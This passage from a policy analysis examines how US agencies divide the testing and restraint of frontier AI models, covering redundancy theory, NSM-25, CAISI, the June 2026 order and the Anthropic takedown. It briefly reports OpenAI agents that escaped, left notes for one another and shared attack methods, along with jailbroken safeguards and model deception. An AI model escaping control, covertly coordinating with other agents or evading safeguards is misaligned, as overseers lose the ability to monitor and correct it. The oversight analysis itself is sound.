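The same arithmetic is a reason to have two agencies watch AI. If each independently catches 80 percent of problems, the second will catch 80 percent of what the first misses, and together they will catch 96 percent. No plausible increase in one agency's budget is likely to match that.

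Unlike brake circuits, agencies know about each other, and each may relax because the other exists. If each then catches only 50 percent of problems, together they will catch 75 percent, which is less than the roughly 80 percent that one attentive agency would catch alone. To match that agency, each must catch about 55 percent. The agencies also have to be independent. If three agencies all rely on the same NSA test, a flaw in the test will mislead all three.

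People do relax in this way, at least in the laboratory. In the experiment *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people watched an automated system for failures, either alone or with a partner. The pairs did no better than people working alone, because each member made less effort. When members of a pair expected feedback on their individual performance, they worked as hard as people working alone, and the pairs did better. Two agencies might also work harder if Congress could see what each had caught and missed.

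Scott Sagan applied this reasoning to guards at nuclear sites after September 11. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he warned that adding guards could make a site less secure because one fault can defeat several protections at once, people leave the work to others, and people take more risks when they feel protected. Ghaffarzadegan's computer simulation in *How a System Backfires* (2008) supported two of the three reasons. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), Bunn agreed that guards differ from machine parts because they affect each other's performance, and extended the point to almost any decision about how many people to assign to safety or security. The objection weakens Landau's argument for merely adding agencies, but leaves a good case for adding independent ones that answer separately for their work.

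In *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, Ting (2003) uses a mathematical model to work out when extra agencies help a political principal, such as Congress. The principal chooses how many agencies will handle a task, and the agencies have their own goals and decide how hard to work. Having several agencies can help Congress get its way when none of them wants what it wants. Duplication helps less if even one agency largely shares Congress's goals, and the agencies may then do worse together than one would alone because each leaves the work to the others. Congress may also not need a second agency if it can threaten to take the job away from the first.

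So the value of adding an agency depends on what the agencies want. If Congress wanted strict testing of AI models and every agency mainly wanted to please the industry, a second tester could be valuable. If CAISI already wanted to test strictly, Congress might do better to fund it properly than to give the same job to three other agencies, which might then leave the work to CAISI. But an agency's goals are hard to observe. *A Theory of Jurisdictional Assignments in Bureaucracies* (Ting 2002) presents another model, in which lawmakers cannot see agencies' choices and have to judge them by results that partly reflect luck. When catastrophes are rare, Congress may learn very little about the quality of monitoring from years without one.

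### What the theories predict for AI

Agencies will probably compete to run classified cyber tests. The work resembles what the NSA and CISA already do, gives agencies a reason to ask for money, and offers early access to powerful tools. An agency can also show success fairly easily by counting the software flaws it found and helped to fix, while secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to count the ones it missed. For similar reasons, the Energy Department will probably be happy to test whether models can help someone build a nuclear weapon.

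Agencies are likely to be much less eager to claim loss of control. No large agency has a workforce trained for it or a group of supporters demanding that it act. An official who investigated would also run into the expertise-authority gap. If an agency found that a company could no longer reliably control its best model, it would have no power to stop the company from using the model, but there would be a record that the agency knew. Not knowing would therefore be safer for the agency, but not for anyone else.

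If vigorous organizations are as imperialistic as Allison thought, we should expect some agency to try to claim responsibility for loss-of-control risks once they look important enough. But by Wilson's account, agencies will hold back if the task threatens their mission or independence. CAISI is the most likely exception, because testing models is already its main job and it has few older missions to protect. Even CAISI might want to study the danger without taking responsibility for preventing it, since it needs companies to keep cooperating.

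An agency might also take on only the part of a new risk that resembles its existing work. For example, a cyber agency could treat an incident like the escape of AI agents that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 as an ordinary break-in. It could find the security flaw and help the victim without asking why the agents broke in or whether their developer could have stopped them.

A simpler explanation fits much of the same pattern. Agencies may concentrate on cyberattacks because they are the most urgent danger, and neglect loss of control because officials doubt that it will happen. In that case, officials are responding to evidence rather than protecting their turf. Knowing what officials privately believed would help tell the two explanations apart. If an agency's own analysts called loss of control a serious danger and its leaders still asked for neither money nor authority to deal with it,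 that would support the bureaucratic explanation. If agencies began asking for responsibility for it soon after better evidence appeared, doubt was probably the main obstacle.

Some of the evidence, including the NSA's wish for access to all models, was already public by December 2026, so it should not count as a successful prediction. The Treasury is a harder case because it helps lead the June cyber framework despite having little background in AI. If it lobbied for the role, Wilson's theory does not easily explain why. If the president assigned the role, it is little evidence of what the Treasury wanted.

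The clearest evidence against the predictions would be an established agency asking Congress for a legal duty to manage loss of control over AI, before a disaster or a presidential order forced it to, and moving its own staff and money to the work. Further evidence would be the NSA or CISA willingly giving up classified cyber testing to a better-qualified civilian agency without getting anything in return.

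## What did the 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI assign to whom?

President Biden issued the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, also called NSM-25, on October 24, 2024, twelve days before the election that returned Donald Trump to office. It gave federal agencies dozens of assignments. Much of it concerned the government's own use of AI, but one part divided the testing of private companies' frontier models among agencies.

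### The division of labor

The memorandum made the AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI, AI developers' main point of contact in government. A White House fact sheet cited its technical experts' understanding of a quickly changing technology. The institute would lead voluntary, unclassified tests of models before release, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and "system autonomy", roughly how much a model can do without a person directing it. Biden gave the institute 180 days to pursue tests of at least two unreleased models. It would check, among other things, whether they could act maliciously on their own or automate the development of other dangerous models.

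Other agencies would run the classified tests. The NSA would measure how much a model could speed up cyberattacks. The Energy Department would test for nuclear and radiological risks, mostly through its National Nuclear Security Administration, since a realistic test may require restricted data. The department had to write automated tests and give human experts a way to probe models for dangerous answers. It had to finish a first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model.

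The memorandum gave the Energy Department, Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute 210 days to write a joint roadmap for classified testing of AI's chemical and biological risks, with no single agency leading the tests. One question the roadmap had to address was how to keep the tests from being mistaken for weapons development. The Energy Department would also start a pilot project, while Homeland Security would supply information about threats and help interpret the results. CISA, the cyber agency within Homeland Security, would continue applying the institute's guidance to critical infrastructure.

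Any agency that tested a model had to share the results with the AI Safety Institute within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed, so at least one office would see most of the results.

Biden also told the chief AI officers of eleven agencies to form an AI National Security Coordination Group, with the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence as joint chairs. The group covered the government's own use of AI for national security, and Commerce was not one of the eleven agencies. A separate body, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, coordinated work on private companies' models. The AI Safety Institute set it up in November 2024 and chaired it. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, TRAINS put the memorandum's approach into practice. Its first members came from the Pentagon, the Energy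 Department and ten of its laboratories, Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. TRAINS continued under the next president, and by May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

### Did the agencies meet their deadlines?

Most of the deadlines fell after Trump took office on January 20, 2025, and outsiders often can't tell whether agencies met them. Some of the work was secret, and the main reports went to the president through the national security adviser. Just Security noted that the memorandum required no reports to Congress.

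There is more public evidence about the AI Safety Institute's tasks. NIST lists one joint pre-release test that the institute ran with its British counterpart before the institute was renamed in 2025, but that doesn't show whether it reached its target of two. NIST also lists a second draft of the institute's guidance on preventing misuse of models, but no final version. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a related draft until March 31, 2026, almost a year after the institute was due to recommend benchmarks.

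| Task | Agency | Deadline | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form the Coordination Group | Chief AI officers of eleven agencies | December 8, 2024 | Not established |
| Develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities | NSA | February 21, 2025 | Not established |
| Seek to develop tests for nuclear and radiological risk | Energy Department | February 21, 2025 | Partly; tests of one developer's models began in April 2024 |
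| Pursue pre-release tests of at least two frontier models | AI Safety Institute | April 22, 2025 | At least one joint test; the second not established |
| Issue guidance to developers on testing and managing risks | AI Safety Institute | April 22, 2025 | Drafts, but no final version on NIST's list |
| Develop or recommend benchmarks for general capabilities | AI Safety Institute | April 22, 2025 | Not established; related draft in 2026 |
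| Complete first nuclear and radiological evaluations under the 30-day rule | Energy Department | April 22, 2025 | Not established |
| Write a roadmap for classified chemical and biological tests | Energy Department, Homeland Security, AI Safety Institute | May 22, 2025 | Not established |
| Start a pilot project for those tests | Energy Department | July 21, 2025 | Not established |
| Report test findings to the president | AI Safety Institute and Energy Department, separately | July 21, 2025 | Not established |
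| Support the application of institute guidance to infrastructure | CISA | Ongoing | No fixed target |

An agency could arguably have complied with some of these tasks by trying and failing. The AI Safety Institute only had to "pursue" its two tests, subject to companies' cooperation, and the Energy Department had to "seek to develop" its nuclear tests.

### Warnings without a decision

Suppose that in the spring of 2025 the NSA had found that an unreleased model could break into hospital networks with little human help. The NSA would have shared its finding with the AI Safety Institute, which would have warned the developer and passed on any recommended fixes. If the developer had released the model anyway, no agency would have had instructions for what to do next, and Biden had not assigned anyone to decide whether the release could go ahead.

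The public text also named no lead agency for an emergency, such as a model already causing harm or stolen by a foreign state. The memorandum's classified annex may have included more on this, since it dealt with hostile uses of AI.

The memorandum came somewhat closer to making an agency responsible for the risk of losing control of AI. The tests of autonomy gave the AI Safety Institute a reason to look for early signs of this risk, at least in models that companies planned to release. But the classified tests covered only cyberattacks and weapons, and no agency had to find out whether a developer could still control the systems it used internally. Biden told eight agencies to prioritize research on AI safety, but any one of them could easily have left the hardest parts of the problem to the others.

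### Why a memorandum cannot create powers or money

A president can tell agencies how to use the powers and money they already have, but only Congress can pass a law that binds private companies or appropriate money for new work. Both limits appear in the memorandum's closing provisions, which required agencies to follow it "consistent with applicable law and subject to the availability of appropriations". Biden could therefore order the AI Safety Institute to offer tests, but he could not make a developer accept one, nor could he give the institute money to hire more testers.

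After testing AI models for nuclear risks, the Energy Department could recommend corrective action in its yearly assessment, including steps to protect restricted data under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The department could therefore rely on an existing law if a model revealed the design of a nuclear weapon, but that law would not help it with a model that designed computer viruses.

The memorandum created no rights that a court could enforce, so nobody could sue an agency for missing a deadline. Agencies answered to the president for carrying it out, and the next president could simply cancel it. Biden asked several departments to assess whether they needed new legal powers to encourage investment in AI, but he did not ask them to do the same for powers over dangerous models.

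### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

*White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a briefing by the law firm Covington, noted after the election that Trump had promised to rescind Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but that the memorandum's future was uncertain. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, which ended a rule requiring developers to report on their largest models. The memorandum formally remained in force for another sixteen months, even though it took many of its definitions from the revoked order.

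The AI Safety Institute kept its role in 2025 but got a new name without the word "safety". In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that an early draft of the announcement gave the institute largely the same responsibilities. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on June 3, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*.

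The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* kept CAISI as the industry's main contact and the lead on unclassified testing. But it left out system autonomy, which the 2024 memorandum had listed alongside cyber, biological and chemical risks. It told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", a phrase NIST still used in November 2026. It also told CAISI to look for "covert, malicious behavior" in foreign adversaries' AI systems. CAISI was not told to do the same for American systems, although an American model could also deceive its developer.

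Lutnick also assigned CAISI to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. CAISI therefore tests American companies' products for danger while defending those companies' interests abroad, which is a mild version of the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict of interest.

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 put NIST, including CAISI, in charge of working with industry to add AI to standards and plans for responding to incidents, according to *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a presentation by two NIST staff members. NIST held a workshop on the subject in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. Six months later, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed "clarifying coordination and responsibilities" among developers, deployers and users as future work.

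Officials had made more progress on defining the problem. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) described a "control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that compromise their operator's rules or safeguards. The document recommends ten practices, including shutting down unwanted activity and notifying the government. It is some evidence against the prediction that agencies would avoid addressing loss of control, since three of them published it a few months after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped. But all ten practices are voluntary, so the agencies did not take on the power to prevent loss of control.

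### The memorandum of June 2026

On June 5, 2026, Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). In the accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House blamed the old memorandum for "ideological mandates" and for leaving the military dependent on single suppliers. The new memorandum mostly covers AI that security agencies use themselves. Trump did not address it to the commerce secretary, and it mentions neither Commerce nor CAISI.

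| 2024 assignment | Public text of the June 2026 memorandum |
|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute as contact for developers and unclassified tester | No mention; CAISI continues under the Commerce Department's 2025 statement |
| NSA's classified cyber tests of frontier models | Replaced by standard test methods for national security AI; a separate order of June 2 covers frontier models' cyber capabilities |
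| Energy Department's nuclear and radiological tests | No mention |
| Chemical and biological roadmap and pilot project | No mention |
| Sharing of test results with the institute | No mention |
| Coordination Group | No mention; several agencies must write a joint strategy on AI risk instead |
| Research on AI safety | Kept in a narrower form, for AI that serves agencies' missions |
| Protection of American AI from foreign spies | Kept, with new security partnerships for willing companies |
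| Agency heads' responsibility for their own use of AI | Kept |

Agencies can continue work that the president's instructions no longer mention, so the Energy Department didn't have to stop testing AI models for nuclear dangers. Trump ordered a classified annex within 90 days, and that annex could restore any of the missing assignments. But the public text gives no agency the job of testing private companies' models for nuclear, chemical or biological dangers.

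Two former officials disagree in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* about how much changed. Vinh Nguyen, formerly of the NSA, writes that Biden routed frontier testing through NIST while Trump "brings testing in-house". Michael Horowitz, formerly of the Pentagon, sees "more continuity than change". Horowitz is probably closer to right about the AI that security agencies use, because Biden had already left the testing of those systems to the agencies planning to use them and had expressly excluded it from the AI Safety Institute's responsibilities. The larger change is that Trump's memorandum has no equivalent to Biden's plan for testing models that threaten people outside the government.

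The government now assigns responsibility much more clearly for the AI it uses itself. Security agencies must ensure that the systems they adopt are controllable, meaning that someone can monitor them and take corrective action. Commanders and agency heads are responsible for lawful use, and agencies can put their requirements into contracts. None of this applies to a model that a company uses only in-house.

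The memorandum also tells agencies to make sure that no company can disable a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Nguyen and Horowitz connect this requirement to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of its models. It could also matter in an accident, because a developer that discovered a dangerous fault in a military system might need the government's permission before shutting it down. The public text doesn't name the official who would give that permission.

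## Who has tested and restrained frontier models since 2025?

At the start of 2026, CAISI was the government's main tester of unreleased models. It had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and no other office was seriously competing for the job. After Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release publicly, several departments and White House offices decided that they should have a role in testing too.

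### A missing director and a deleted web page

That same month the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI, but he lasted four days. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that Burns was still joining the department when it picked Chris Fall instead. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House stepped in to remove Burns, partly out of antipathy toward Anthropic. Both accounts could be true if the White House objected and Commerce made the change. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

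On May 5, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* repeated that CAISI was the industry's main contact in government. Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, which let testers see what a model could do for someone who bypassed them. The agreements also allowed classified testing, and evaluators from other agencies could take part.

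By May 11 the announcement had disappeared, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Gold's sources said the White House had asked for the deletion because the page would conflict with an executive order that Trump planned to sign. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reported that nobody told CAISI's staff the reason. The deletion did not cancel the agreements, and CAISI kept testing models. But CAISI was also told to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of interagency meetings, where other agencies might have learned its test results.

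Meanwhile, in early May, the National Cyber Director's office was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI used by federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). The office also proposed a large evaluation center under the director of national intelligence. Commerce officials resisted. One person called the dispute a "knife fight" in an interview with Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku for *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*. Most public information about the dispute comes from anonymous sources, some of whom probably had a side in it, so their accounts of who wanted what are more reliable than their accounts of why.

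### The signing that phone calls stopped

Trump was due to sign the executive order on May 21. About three hours before the ceremony, with some company executives already flying to Washington, the White House called it off. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) traced the reversal to a call that morning from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg made similar calls, according to Fortune (2026). Sacks reportedly relayed an industry worry that a voluntary review would become a licensing system and slow American companies down. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the country's lead over China.

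The industry was divided. OpenAI supported the order, according to Semafor, and Musk's own company, xAI, had agreed to CAISI's tests only two weeks earlier. The president's supporters were also divided. Days before the planned signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures in Trump's movement had urged the president to make testing of advanced models mandatory.

Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the order was about as mild as a serious response could be. They were more troubled that the White House had no reliable way to settle the argument. They warned that without an order, the government would still get access to models, but through back channels and on terms that varied by case.

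On June 2, Trump signed an order nearly identical to the May draft. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, found two notable changes. The order cut the government's early access to a model from a maximum of 90 days to 30 (some in the industry had wanted 14), and it added the commerce secretary, whose department employed the testers, to the list of officials to consult.

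### How the June order works

The text of the order sets out a voluntary process for models with advanced cyber capabilities:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA build the classified benchmark and work out the threshold for a "covered frontier model". They consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and Commerce, through the director of NIST.
2. The NSA's director makes the "determination", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and others from the Pentagon.
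3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
4. If the model does, the developer can give the government up to 30 days of early access.
5. The developer and the government together choose partners who will get the model early, so that they can use it to defend critical infrastructure.

The second step is ambiguous because "such a determination" could mean setting the threshold, labeling a particular model, or both. Most commentators assume that the NSA's director does at least the labeling. Commerce has no vote at any step, and its advice formally comes from NIST's director, not from the head of CAISI.

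The order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws, run by the Treasury. AI models can now find flaws faster than people can repair them, and several organizations may be scanning the same software at once. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the scanning, confirm that reported flaws are real, and decide which repairs to release first. Companies take part voluntarily. Frazier and Rozenshtein could not see why the Treasury would run this instead of CISA or NIST, but suggested it might reflect the influence of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who took Mythos seriously as a threat to banks.

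CISA, one of the Treasury's two partners, had lost a third of its staff and nearly all of its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center. It had not had a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office.

The order's clause against mandatory licensing addresses Sacks's objection, but it applies only to the section on frontier models. A later clause preserves every power agencies already have under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to impose a license requirement.

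### The pause on publications, and the case for each tester

On June 9 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI and its British counterpart still published a preliminary assessment in July of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose safeguards failed to stop it from attempting cyberattacks in their tests. But Representative Ro Khanna complained in a letter that CAISI's latest reports on Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship (Khanna 2026). Under the administration's own AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to study both and publish the results where appropriate.

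The pause was part of a larger argument over whether the NSA or CAISI should lead. The NSA has far more money and people, and it knows how foreign governments attack computers. A benchmark score means little without that knowledge, because a model that solves difficult puzzles may still be useless against a well-defended network. National security officials argued that intelligence agencies should examine any model capable of serious cyberattacks before its release. Secrecy also has a legitimate purpose, because a detailed public report on how a model breaks into systems could help an attacker.

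CAISI's supporters told Gold that it was the only agency properly staffed for the work and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate testing. Commerce officials added that companies would stop cooperating voluntarily if an intelligence agency ran the tests, and that other countries would see the tests as a weapon. Senator Budd valued CAISI's publications, which help outside researchers and warn American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. Tech Policy Press objected that when an intelligence agency is the main evaluator, the public may never find out what it concluded.

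Later events weakened the argument that companies would refuse to cooperate. In August the leading developers agreed to a framework under which the NSA designates models. But they agreed less than two months after Commerce showed what it could do to a company that displeased the administration, so their agreement is only modest evidence that they trust the NSA.

The NSA and CAISI could both run the tests. CAISI's agreements already allowed classified work, the NSA already worked with CAISI, and Budd asked the White House to let them keep working together. A sensible division might give the NSA classified cyber tests and leave most other tests to CAISI, much as Biden's memorandum had done. The harder dispute is over which agency deals with the companies, decides what to publish, and tells the president whether a model is safe enough. Neither agency can stop a release, and the arguments on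 both sides had little to do with whether developers could control their own systems.

### Commerce takes Anthropic's models off the market

In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a general-use version of Mythos with extra safeguards. The company had spent weeks testing those safeguards with the US government, the British institute and private testers. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government had explicitly approved the release.

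On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Bessent that Amazon researchers had jailbroken the model, meaning they had got around its safeguards. Amazon is a cloud provider for AI companies and a large investor in Anthropic. Axios' *AI+* (2026) reports that the government called Anthropic at 1 p.m. on Friday and told it to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the company's source, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and learned only that there was a "national security threat". A letter imposing export controls arrived before 6 p.m., and customers had lost access by about 10 p.m.

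Commerce did not publish the letter, and accounts differ on what it required. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described an order to suspend all access by foreign nationals, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own employees. Fortune (2026) also called it a ban on foreign nationals' use. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) described a requirement to get a license before giving any foreign person access. The law firm's version is probably closer to the letter's wording, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later announced that "a license is no longer required", as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. The difference had little practical effect that evening, because Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from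 Americans at short notice and switched off both models for everyone.

Anthropic also disputed the danger. It said the jailbreak essentially meant asking Fable to read some software and fix the flaws, which other public models could do without a jailbreak. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who was shown Amazon's report by Anthropic, agreed that the response seemed out of proportion. More than 40 cybersecurity specialists signed a letter asking the government to reverse the decision, although some may have wanted the model back for their own work. Mayer Brown saw some factual basis for the worry that foreign military intelligence might use such models, but found no precedent for a license requirement that covered every foreign person in the world.

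Administration officials replied that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the June 2 order. The complaint is strange because the order is voluntary and the framework for complying with it was not due until August 1.

CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before the takedown. Fall reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities, but Transformer found that the tests had little influence on the decision. It attributed the outcome to a contest among people with access to the president, including Sacks, Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. Lutnick was apparently less influential. The gap between expertise and authority therefore existed even inside Commerce, where no procedure required the people using the legal power to follow the testers' findings or even respond to them.

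Commerce lifted the restriction in stages. On June 26 Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of trusted organizations from the license requirement for Mythos 5. The letter granting the exemption said Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce withdrew the remaining controls on June 30.

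### A request to OpenAI

The government handled OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, differently. On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the National Cyber Director's office and the Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model". Mayer Brown describes a company, evidently OpenAI, that gave its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9.

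Within two weeks, Commerce had issued a compulsory letter to one developer, and two White House offices had made a request to another. The treatment may have differed partly because Fable was already public, while OpenAI could still change its plans. But no published rule set out which treatment a company should expect. Transformer's account of who shaped these decisions doesn't mention the NSA, although Trump had just given its director the job of deciding which models were dangerous enough to be covered.

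Officials were also arguing about who was in charge. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. Lutnick had reportedly been out of favor until the letter to Anthropic restored his standing. This fits the theory that officials compete for tasks that bring visible credit. Bessent's role could also fit Wilson's theory, if protecting banks is enough to bring AI within the Treasury's mission.

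On July 20 Commerce confirmed that another CAISI director, Fall, was resigning after three months. CyberScoop reported that the department gave no further details and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would also serve as CAISI's acting head. Khanna's letter referred to reports that the White House had forced Fall out.

### The secret framework of August

The White House finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline but decided not to publish it. On August 4 officials went over it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. A White House official said on August 3 that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

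People at the meetings described parts of the framework to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). It covers closed models that have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose a "national security risk", but does not clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment with a log of everyone who uses it. Various officials carry out the review, rather than a single office.

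Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies at the briefing agreed to the framework. OpenAI and Google had already shown models to the government before releasing them in July, and the framework largely formalized that practice. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't check whether a company has submitted a particular model, or what happened if it did. Semafor reported that companies that missed the briefing might not volunteer for a process they knew little about. Developers of open models feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval.

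One reported rule that could matter for loss of control would limit employees' access to a model during the review. Nolan took "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would briefly restrict a company's internal use of a powerful model, but only after the company had chosen to submit it. Officials also asked for models as close to release as possible, which would probably have been too late for the OpenAI agents that escaped in the summer. OpenAI's researchers traced that incident to early May, when agents testing an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another and later shared partial methods of attack.

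A range of critics attacked the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling," according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favors light regulation, saw a "de facto licensing regime" that could be more burdensome than Biden's approach. Representative Lori Trahan wanted oversight in a civilian agency that the public could question. In September a coalition from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The framework was still secret on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who had access to it.

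### The administration's defense

The administration's main argument for sharing the work is that AI affects many industries. Some people in Washington also defended the loose arrangement to Gold, saying that it is flexible and that formal rules could soon be out of date.

The events of 2026 give this defense some support. The Treasury understood what Mythos might do to banks, and Bessent's concern persuaded Wiles to reopen contact with Anthropic while the Pentagon was still hostile to it. Amazon's warning also reached the government through Bessent, after officials had reportedly approved Fable. If the jailbreak had been as serious as officials feared, a warning through a second route would have alerted the government to a problem that the first testers missed, which is the benefit Landau expected from overlapping agencies.

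But several agencies can supply information without all sharing the decision. The Treasury could have passed Amazon's report to CAISI and asked for an answer by Monday. An urgent threat might have justified acting first and testing afterward, but then someone should have been responsible for explaining why the earlier approval was wrong. Flexibility is also a poor reason for having treated Anthropic and OpenAI differently unless officials can say what they were adapting to.

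### Which failures came from divided responsibility?

To judge fairly which setbacks of 2026 came from having no agency in charge, we can imagine that Congress had already given one agency the duty and legal power to deal with frontier AI risks, with the same president, the same advisers and no extra money.

| Event | Main cause | Would a single owner have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of Burns | Politics, if the White House acted out of hostility to Anthropic | Probably not |
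| Deletion of the May 5 announcement | Divided responsibility | Probably |
| Cancelled signing on May 21 | Disagreement over policy | No, but the agency could have kept working without the order |
| Pause on CAISI's reports | Both a preference for secrecy and a dispute over who leads | Perhaps |
| Takedown of Fable soon after its reported approval | Mostly divided responsibility | It might still have happened, but less abruptly |
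| Different treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI | Divided responsibility, and perhaps hostility to Anthropic | Partly |
| Secrecy of the August framework | A policy choice | No |
| Vacancies at CAISI and cuts at CISA | Lack of staff and money | No |

The deleted announcement is the clearest example of a coordination failure. Commerce told companies that CAISI was their main contact while the White House was preparing to give the lead to others. A single agency would have been unlikely to make both plans in the same week, though it could also have changed its mind.

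The Fable case is more serious, but it is less clear that divided responsibility was the cause. A single responsible agency could also have withdrawn its approval after receiving Amazon's report, and regulators sometimes recall products they had allowed. But that agency would have had to weigh the report against its own tests, and Anthropic would have known whom to ask for the evidence. The explanation also depends heavily on the claim of "explicit approval", which comes from a source at Anthropic. If the government had only finished its tests without objecting, the reversal was smaller.

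Disagreement over policy probably did more damage than the dispute over jurisdiction in May. Trump was reluctant to regulate AI, and a unified agency reporting to him would have faced the same reluctance. A law might have protected an agency's duties and its right to publish, but not its budget or the choice of its director.

The shortage of staff is a separate problem. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, about six models would be under review at any time if each review took 90 days, and about two if each took 30 days. CAISI had roughly thirty people for these reviews and all its other work, and making it solely responsible would not have given it more staff.

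## What can the US government legally learn from AI developers or order them to do?

More staff would let CAISI review more of the models that companies submit, but neither extra staff nor the June 2026 order obliges any company to submit one. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order cites no statute, and that courts would quickly block a mandatory review without one. An official who wants something from an unwilling developer therefore has to find an older law that applies. Congress wrote most of the laws that might apply to deal with war production, foreign trade, patents, misleading business practices and untrustworthy suppliers.

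| Power | Who holds it | What triggers it | What it can compel | Known use on a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act surveys | President, acting through Commerce | A study of industry's capacity to support national defense | Reports, records, inspections, testimony | Reports on large models, until January 2025 |
| Defense Production Act priority orders | President, acting through the Pentagon and other departments | A national defense need | Accepting government orders and filling them first | Threatened against Anthropic in February 2026 |
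| Export controls | Commerce | An export, or a release of technology to a foreigner | Getting a license or stopping | Anthropic, June 2026 |
| Emergency economic powers | President, usually through the Treasury | A declared emergency over a foreign threat | Ending transactions and supplying records of them | None known |
| Invention secrecy | Patent office, on a defense agency's advice | A patent application | Silence about the invention | None public |
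| Classification | Authorized officials | Government ownership or control of the information | Secrecy | Only through government work |
| Consumer protection | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Suspected deception or unfairness, or a market study | Documents and written answers | OpenAI in 2023; several developers since |
| Supply-chain exclusion | Defense secretary; other agency heads under one of the two laws | A risk to government systems | Nothing directly; it shuts a supplier out | Anthropic, March 2026 |

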